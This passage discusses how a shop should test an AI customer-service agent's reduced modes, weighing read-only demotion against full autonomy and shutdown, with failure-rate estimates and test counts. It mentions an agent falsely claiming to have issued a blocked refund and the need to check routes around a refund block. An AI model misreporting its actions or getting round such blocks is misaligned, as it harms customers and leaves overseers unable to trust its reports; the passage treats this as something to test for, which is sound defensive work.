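Read-only mode doesn't need every test that full autonomy does, because a read-only agent can't pay the wrong person. Once the shop has shown that the refund block holds, it doesn't need to test whether a read-only agent calculates refunds correctly.

The shop also has reason to test full autonomy more because it uses that mode far more often. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 contacts a day and spends two days a year in read-only mode and 363 in full autonomy. A 1% failure rate in full autonomy would affect 36,300 contacts a year, while a 14% failure rate in read-only mode would affect 2,800. Failures in full autonomy can also cost more, because they include bad payments. On those figures, a shop with a fixed testing budget should spend most of it on full autonomy.

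But a mode with fewer permissions can fail in ways that full autonomy doesn't. For example, an agent may claim to have issued a refund that the shop blocked, which it has no reason to do when it can issue refunds. Frozen jobs, overloaded reviewers and duplicate payments after restoration also come from the demotion itself, so further testing of the normal mode won't reveal them. The 2,800 bad contacts would all fall within two days, when staff are already dealing with the original fault and may believe the agent is now safe.

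The shop also uses a reduced mode only after something has gone wrong, so tests on an agent that is working properly may be too optimistic. For example, an agent using the wrong returns policy would keep using it in read-only mode. The shop can partly address this by running some tests with a deliberate fault, such as an outdated policy page, and checking whether reviewers notice.

It is reasonable to test each mode until the results can support the decision that depends on them. For this shop, that means checking every route around a block, running about a hundred conversations without a failure before preferring demotion to a shutdown, and running 300 without a failure if it wants to rule out failure rates above 1%. Most of this work can be reused because the same questions and graders work for every mode. The first few tests are probably the most valuable, since simple tests would have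 caught the bugs behind many of the catastrophic failures in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

A team that can't do this much testing should offer fewer reduced modes. One well-tested read-only mode and a full shutdown would serve it better than several partial modes that it first tries during an incident.
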